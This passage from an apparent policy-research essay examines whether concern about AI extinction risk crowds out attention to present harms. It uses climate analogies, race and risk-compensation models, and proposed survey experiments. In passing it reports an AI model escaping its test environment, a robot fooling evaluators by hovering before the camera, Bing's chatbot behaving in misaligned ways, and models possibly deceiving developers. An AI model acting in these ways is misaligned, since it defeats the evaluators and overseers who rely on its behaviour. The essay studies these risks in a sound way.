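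Grunewald's method could not detect such a loss, because people do not search for a harm that has no name. Search interest would be zero before and after a wave of extinction headlines. But this objection applies to most AI policy, including laws on immediate harms. A Californian rule on hiring software may leave out workers in Kenya as completely as a rule on frontier models does. Less talk of extinction would not by itself put those workers' experience on the agenda.

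*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the more familiar argument that governments should put documented harms first because the evidence for them is better. It claims that none of the conditions for an AI catastrophe, such as strategic misalignment, has appeared, and that catastrophe should not get priority without concrete, replicable evidence. An OpenAI model's escape from its test environment, mentioned earlier, makes it harder to maintain that none of these conditions has appeared.

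Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that requiring a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They add that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s benefited from similar calls to wait for evidence. They want early regulation to focus on finding and studying risks. Companies can delay rules on both bias and catastrophe by calling for more evidence, without mentioning extinction.

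### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues tried to state the distraction argument precisely enough to assess it. Not all of them are neutral, since one works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, on investment, public debate, companies and legislation. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one premise.

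For each alleged effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from immediate harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does existential risk talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment has risen sharply | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily |
| Technology executives dominate debate and promote self-regulation | They are prominent, but so are academics and others | Probably not; they already had power and money | It could |
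| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | It could, if they played down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | Newsom's 2024 veto suggests not | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues cite a nearly eightfold rise in funding for generative AI, to $25.2 billion in 2023. ChatGPT could have caused both this rise and the new fear of extinction. They also observe that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products, so executives who wanted to avoid regulation would not normally advertise a risk of extinction. This is a reasonable point about industries in general, but it does not quite answer the critics, who say that AI companies use a distant danger to draw attention away from a present one.

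Companies' actions give the critics only limited support. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate images in 2024, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about catastrophe would have little reason to silence staff who were worried about it.

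Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, since attention and resources are not always fixed. They accept that some distraction is possible. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do little to prevent a loss of control, so a laboratory with a fixed budget may have to choose between them. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. But they rely on Grunewald's figures for attention and funding, so their agreement with Grunewald is not independent confirmation.

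Their version of the argument may also be harder to defend than it needs to be, because it lists four effects together when one could be enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each effect has an 80 percent chance of existing, a 30 percent chance of being caused by existential risk talk if it exists, and a 50 percent chance of then distracting from immediate harms. Each effect has only a 12 percent chance of meeting all three conditions. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one meets them is still about 40 percent (1 − 0.88⁴). Someone can therefore think each effect is unlikely to meet all three conditions and still think the overall claim is worth checking.

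The fourth effect has become more plausible since they wrote. They considered a law that would regulate companies only once AI reached certain future capabilities, and found no sign that politicians were taking that approach. The 2026 drafts in Congress do not go that far, but they would strengthen federal oversight of the most powerful models while weakening the states' power to act on other harms. If Congress passes such a law, researchers would then need to find out whether its supporters gave up the state protections out of concern about catastrophe or because companies asked them to.

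## Which climate findings apply to AI risks

The distraction claim is about two threats from AI, while other disputes in AI policy are about two remedies, such as whether better safety techniques weaken the case for limiting what companies may build. The table lists each question with the most structurally similar climate comparison and an assessment of how well the climate results should transfer.

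| AI question | Closest climate comparison | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does talk of extinction reduce worry about present harms? | Worry about climate change during COVID-19 | Partial | Both AI threats come from one technology, so worry can spread more easily |
| Does it reduce attention to present harms? | Climate news and posts during COVID-19 | Good | Readers' time and news space are limited in both cases |
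| Does preparing society for AI weaken support for limits on development? | Adaptation and mitigation | Good | One remedy acts on the cause, the other on the damage |
| Does news of safety progress weaken support for limits? | Solar geoengineering and mitigation | Partial | A safety technique sounds much less alarming than dimming the sun |
| Does an easy rule weaken support for a strict one? | Green energy default and carbon tax | Good | People can choose the easy measure and drop the hard one |
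| Do safer methods lead developers to take more risk? | Governments and companies that expect carbon removal | Weak | AI developers race against each other for a large prize |

### Two threats from one technology

People who hear that an AI system might escape human control may conclude that AI is more dangerous in other ways too. News of COVID-19 gave people no such reason to worry more about climate change, because the two have separate causes. Pandemic surveys still found that worry about the virus displaced little worry about the climate, so worry about extinction should displace even less worry about AI's present harms. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi fit this expectation. However, their participants did not merge the two dangers, since a factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together, separated existential risks from immediate ones.

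The finding that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic probably carries over to AI risks more directly. Competition for attention may be stronger between two AI stories than between a virus and the climate. An editor who has just run a long article about extinction may feel the paper has covered AI for the week, and a parliamentary committee may hold only one hearing on AI that month.

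Combining the two threats in one message may also have a drawback. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insuring AI developers, describes a survey in which about 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. When the examples of safety research included work on unfair or biased AI, the combined share stayed the same but fewer experts chose "much more". They may have cared just as much about catastrophe but averaged their answers over a broader list that included work they considered less urgent.

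A single law can address two AI risks more easily than it could address both the pandemic and climate change. An independent audit could catch both a model that discriminates and one that helps people build weapons, whereas a vaccine programme does not reduce emissions. Other AI measures reduce one danger but worsen another. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets outsiders examine the model and spreads power over AI to more people, but it also lets anyone cheaply remove the model's safeguards. A ban on publishing weights would reduce misuse but strengthen the largest companies.

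International limits on development raise a similar problem. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, supports serious efforts to set up such limits but worries that they could push development into a single project or rely on one country's military dominance. He accepts that unrestrained development could concentrate power too. Someone who opposes a measure against extinction because it could concentrate power disagrees about which danger the measure would make worse, rather than being distracted from extinction.

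People's prior knowledge also differs. Solar geoengineering was new to most participants in the climate experiments, whereas many people use AI and already have views about it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. In a YouGov poll from October 2025, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. One more article about AI should change such opinions less than a first encounter with geoengineering would.

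Party politics makes the climate results harder to apply to AI. American views on climate policy have followed party lines for years, and several experiments found different effects on liberals and conservatives. Those differences are a poor guide to AI, where the same message about jobs, children and loss of control worked with both liberal and conservative focus groups in 2026. That could change quickly if a party adopted one AI danger as its cause, since people took cues from politicians on climate change. AI also changes much faster than the climate, so an experiment's findings about public opinion may hold for only a year or two.

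### Societal adaptation and limits on development

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest AI equivalent of the old dispute over climate adaptation. The paper distinguishes measures that change which AI systems developers build or release from measures that reduce the harm once a system is in use. It calls the second group societal adaptation and compares it to climate adaptation, and it compares limits on AI to emissions cuts.

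One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. The company could defend itself without any change to the AI system. It could make its employees' contact details harder to find, which would prevent some attacks, and train staff to recognise the emails, so that fewer attacks succeed. It could also put false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in can do less with what they steal.

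Bernardi and colleagues feared that readers would take their paper as a call to emphasize limits on AI less. They wrote that limits remain crucial and that adaptation should not leave developers free to release risky systems. Climate advocates had the same fear about adaptation measures such as sea walls, but in experiments, reading about adaptation rarely lowered support for mitigation. The two cases are similar enough for this to be mildly reassuring about AI.

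Climate mitigation has become easier as solar and wind power have become cheaper, but limits on AI get harder to enforce as the cost of building a given system falls. Training GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. A government that moved money from limits to adaptation could be responding sensibly to these trends, so falling support for limits would not by itself show that adaptation had crowded them out.

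Bernardi and colleagues also see it as an advantage that adaptation would let society release more powerful systems, or publish more model weights, at an acceptable risk. This substitution is rational in the two-remedy climate model, but it becomes a mistake if the defences work less well than people think. It is harder to check how well defences work against AI than how well a sea wall works, because AI's part in causing a harm is often indirect and defences against last year's systems may not stop this year's.

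Limits can also make adaptation work better. If a company releases a new system to a few users before everyone else, hospitals and banks have time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. Emissions cuts similarly give people time to build sea walls, but over decades instead of months.

### News of technical safety progress

Technical safety research is a different kind of remedy because it changes the AI system itself. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making a system act as its developer intends. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) strongly support this research but warn that it could create a "false sense of security" and so prevent other precautions.

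They describe several ways this could happen. A system may only appear to be aligned. For example, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A technique may work on current systems and fail on more capable ones, so the danger is low only for a while. Companies may also publicise safety work mainly to improve their reputations or avoid regulation.

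Guest and colleagues' most uncomfortable example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023, which behaved in blatantly misaligned ways. Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques to improve its behaviour. They suggest that the company's failure to do so may have been good for the world, because the episode did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. If they are right, a partial fix would have left fewer people aware of it.

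Applying the climate findings to AI risks is an inference. General searches of the research literature found no experiment on whether news of safety progress lowers public support for AI regulation. The nearest evidence is therefore the geoengineering experiments, which suggest that realistic descriptions of geoengineering have little effect on support for prevention, while very optimistic ones can lower it. Consistent with this pattern, *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of AI safety benchmarks, advises developers not to claim they have improved safety unless it has improved by more than general gains in capability would bring.

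The reassuring part of the geoengineering results may not apply to AI. Solar geoengineering alarmed many readers, which could have offset any complacency it caused. Better testing of AI models doesn't sound desperate, so news of it might reassure people more. But a journalist who explains a test for deception also has to explain that models might deceive their developers, which could frighten readers who had never thought about it.

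The effect could also change as the research succeeds. In the 2026 climate game by Cherry and colleagues, players contributed less to mitigation as geoengineering became more effective and more certain. AI safety techniques are still unreliable, so a null result today might not hold after a breakthrough.

The experiments on the green energy default suggest that lawmakers might adopt a voluntary code for AI companies in place of a licensing law. A minister choosing between the two is in much the same position as the participants who could introduce the default and drop the carbon tax. Companies that would find licensing expensive have a reason to promote the code, just as fossil fuel companies have a reason to promote carbon removal.

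However, AI companies have more mixed interests than coal companies do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several other leading American AI companies soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A leading AI company may therefore gain from some limits, whereas a coal company rarely gains from a carbon tax.

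Supporters of slower development present limits and safety research as complements. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on cooperation and deterrence, argues that racing leaves researchers less time to work with systems at each level of capability, so safety is less advanced when more powerful ones arrive. If this is right, limits make safety research more valuable, whereas in the simple climate model a second remedy makes each emissions cut less valuable. Limits and safety research can still compete for the same people. According to Carlsmith, some advocates think the AI safety community should stop technical work and focus on slowing or banning development. Carlsmith disagrees, because technical work could matter in many plausible futures, with or without strong limits.

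### When a safer system increases the danger

A safety improvement can do harm even when everyone knows the exact risk, if the developer bears only part of the loss from a disaster. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem.

For example, suppose releasing a system would bring society 30 units of benefit, including 10 for the developer. A disaster would cause society 1,000 units of harm, including 50 to the developer. The developer gains from release if the chance of disaster is below 20 percent (10/50), but society gains only if it is below 3 percent (30/1,000).

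| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | No | 0 |
| 10% | +5 | Yes | −70 |
| 2% | +9 | Yes | +10 |

A technique that lowers the risk from 30 to 10 percent makes society worse off, but one that lowers it to 2 percent makes society better off. This case is closer to strict moral hazard than most of the climate cases, because other people bear most of the loss. A regulator who could block releases with a risk above 3 percent would remove the problem, so safety research makes regulation more necessary here.

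Competition can push a developer to take more risk. In the safety-performance tradeoff model by Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), a company can build a more powerful system if it accepts more risk. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at any given level of performance, but companies may use it to build a more powerful system instead of a safer one. This can cancel the whole safety benefit, as Modeling Cooperation explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

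Suppose risk rises in proportion to performance, and a system with a performance of 60 has a 10 percent chance of disaster. A breakthrough halves the risk to 5 percent. If competition leads the company to raise performance to 120, the risk returns to 10 percent. But if nobody can afford to go beyond 80, the risk rises only to about 6.7 percent, and most of the benefit remains.

In the model, small safety improvements help most when companies are reckless, because they are already near the limit of what they can build, while more cautious companies have room to take extra risk. Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely that a breakthrough would raise the total risk above its starting level, since that happens in the model only under restrictive assumptions.

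In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes two AI companies more likely to hold back, which looks like the opposite result. The companies choose how fast to develop AI, while safety advances at a steady rate that is slower than their top speed. There is no danger while the leading company stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time.

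Faster safety progress reduces the profit companies give up by holding back. Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race at full speed, and the risk of disaster is the same however far they go past the safe level. If safety advances at a fifth of full speed, keeping pace with it costs them 8 percentage points of growth a year. Racing together then pays better than holding back together unless the risk of disaster is above about 8 percent a year. If safety advances at three-fifths of full speed, that threshold falls to about 4 percent.

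In the same model, research that helps safety catch up encourages restraint, while research that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the safe level encourages racing. The second kind resembles the breakthrough in the tradeoff model, which may explain much of the apparent disagreement. Even with very fast safety progress, each company could still speed up because it expects the other to. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

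In other models, a policy's effect depends on details that surveys of the public can't reveal. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts effort towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if one of them succeeds. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper on the price of computing, finds that cheaper computing can make AI either safer or more dangerous, depending partly on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing power.

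*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a 2025 economics paper, models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak rules that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe, perhaps because the first company leaves the safety work to the second. Stronger, well-placed rules can improve both safety and performance.

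All these models assume that companies consistently weigh safety against profit or performance. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a company under pressure from regulators, staff or the public may instead adopt whatever measures satisfy them. It could then choose a measure that is easy to check over one that reduces the risk more. Climate policy has a similar problem with vague promises of carbon removal.

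People who focus on present harms also worry about risk compensation. *Unsafe at any AUC*, a 2026 critique of the AI industry, suggests that safety features in AI models could lead the people who operate them to take more risks. It recommends that developers and regulators assess the whole system of people and machines that a model is part of.

### A race game with real players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment closest to these models. It analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The player ahead at the end won a prize, but each unsafe choice increased the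 chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of ending it.

Players chose unsafe development about equally often in two versions, one where always choosing it carried a 60 percent chance of a setback and one where it carried a 90 percent chance. If people take more risks when the danger is lower, players should have chosen it more often in the 60 percent version. In a version added later, where the chance of a setback was at most 10 percent, players were somewhat more willing to take risks, but the difference was not statistically significant in the analysis of later rounds.

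The rival's behavior mattered more. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses, and they caution that the patterns are associations, so the paper's title overstates the evidence. They also kept the competition the same in every version, so they could not test what happens when it weakens.

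In this game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. That leaves out the problem that matters most for extinction, which is that one player's risk can harm everyone. In the climate games, one reckless player could ruin the whole group, and the others often paid more towards prevention. AI may be more like those games. Carlsmith gives an example where the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes ahead and wins, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. You may want to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of your own extinction. Restraint can then be in each country's interest as long as it trusts the other to hold back too, as in the disaster game.

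A better test of risk compensation would give randomly chosen pairs a safety breakthrough halfway through the race and make a disaster wipe out both players' earnings. Researchers could then see whether players used the breakthrough to lower the danger or to go faster.

### An experiment on public support

One design could test the distraction claim among the public much more directly than existing studies do. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups, as in the Chicago geoengineering experiment. Everyone would read two texts of the same length, so that no group read more than another.

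| Group | Texts |
|---|---|
| Neither message | Two neutral texts about AI |
| Extinction only | Extinction and a neutral text |
| Present harms only | Present harms and a neutral text |
| Both | Extinction and present harms, in random order |

The neutral texts should also be about AI, perhaps about how engineers make computer chips for it, because any mention of AI might remind people of its dangers. Participants would then rate their support for rules on biased hiring software and, separately, for rules on the most powerful models.

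The measured effect of the extinction message depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that support for rules on hiring software is 50 percent with neither message, 49 percent after the extinction message, 56 percent after the message on present harms and 53 percent after both. The extinction message lowers support by only 1 point compared with the neutral texts, but by 3 points when a newspaper adds it to a story about present harms and by 7 points when it replaces that story. Critics of extinction talk could be wrong about the first comparison and right about the other two. The same data would also show whether talk of present harms weakens support for preventing extinction.

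The experiment should also include a decision that costs participants money. Each person could receive two small bonuses and choose whether to keep or donate each one, the first to a charity that works on AI bias and the second to one that works on extinction risk from AI. Separate bonuses would avoid the forced choice in the German donation experiment, because giving to one charity would not reduce what is left for the other.

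To rule out an effect of 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,713 people

The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and the 1.282 gives an 80 percent chance of passing the equivalence test if the true effect is zero. The four groups therefore need about 6,900 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment had 4,800 people, or about 1,200 per group if the groups were equal. With 80 percent power, it could have ruled out only effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more.

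More demanding questions require many more people. If the extinction message lowers support by 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small to matter much, an experiment with 1,713 people per group has only about a 64 percent chance of passing. Testing whether the message has a different effect when people also read about present harms takes twice as many people per group, or about 13,700 in total, because the comparison uses the averages of all four groups and each adds uncertainty.

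The limit of 0.1 standard deviations also equals a different number of percentage points for different outcomes. If half the public supports a rule, it is 5 points. If only 3 percent of people sign a petition, as in the experiment on AI and jobs, it is 1.7 points, so an effect just inside the limit could still remove more than half of the signatures. Researchers should therefore measure an act that takes some effort but that a large share of people will still do. They should also choose one main policy question and one main act in advance, so that they can't pick whichever result looks most interesting.

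A follow-up survey would show whether any effect lasts, but it would be expensive. In the experiment on AI and jobs, only about a quarter of participants returned after two months. At that rate, researchers would have to start with about 26,000 people to have 1,713 left in each group.

The same design could test whether remedies compete for support. One message would describe a real advance in AI safety and its limits, and the other would argue for a licensing law. The main outcome would be support for licensing. Researchers should also ask how dangerous people think AI is and how much they expect the safety advance to help, because the effects of alarm and complacency on support could cancel out.
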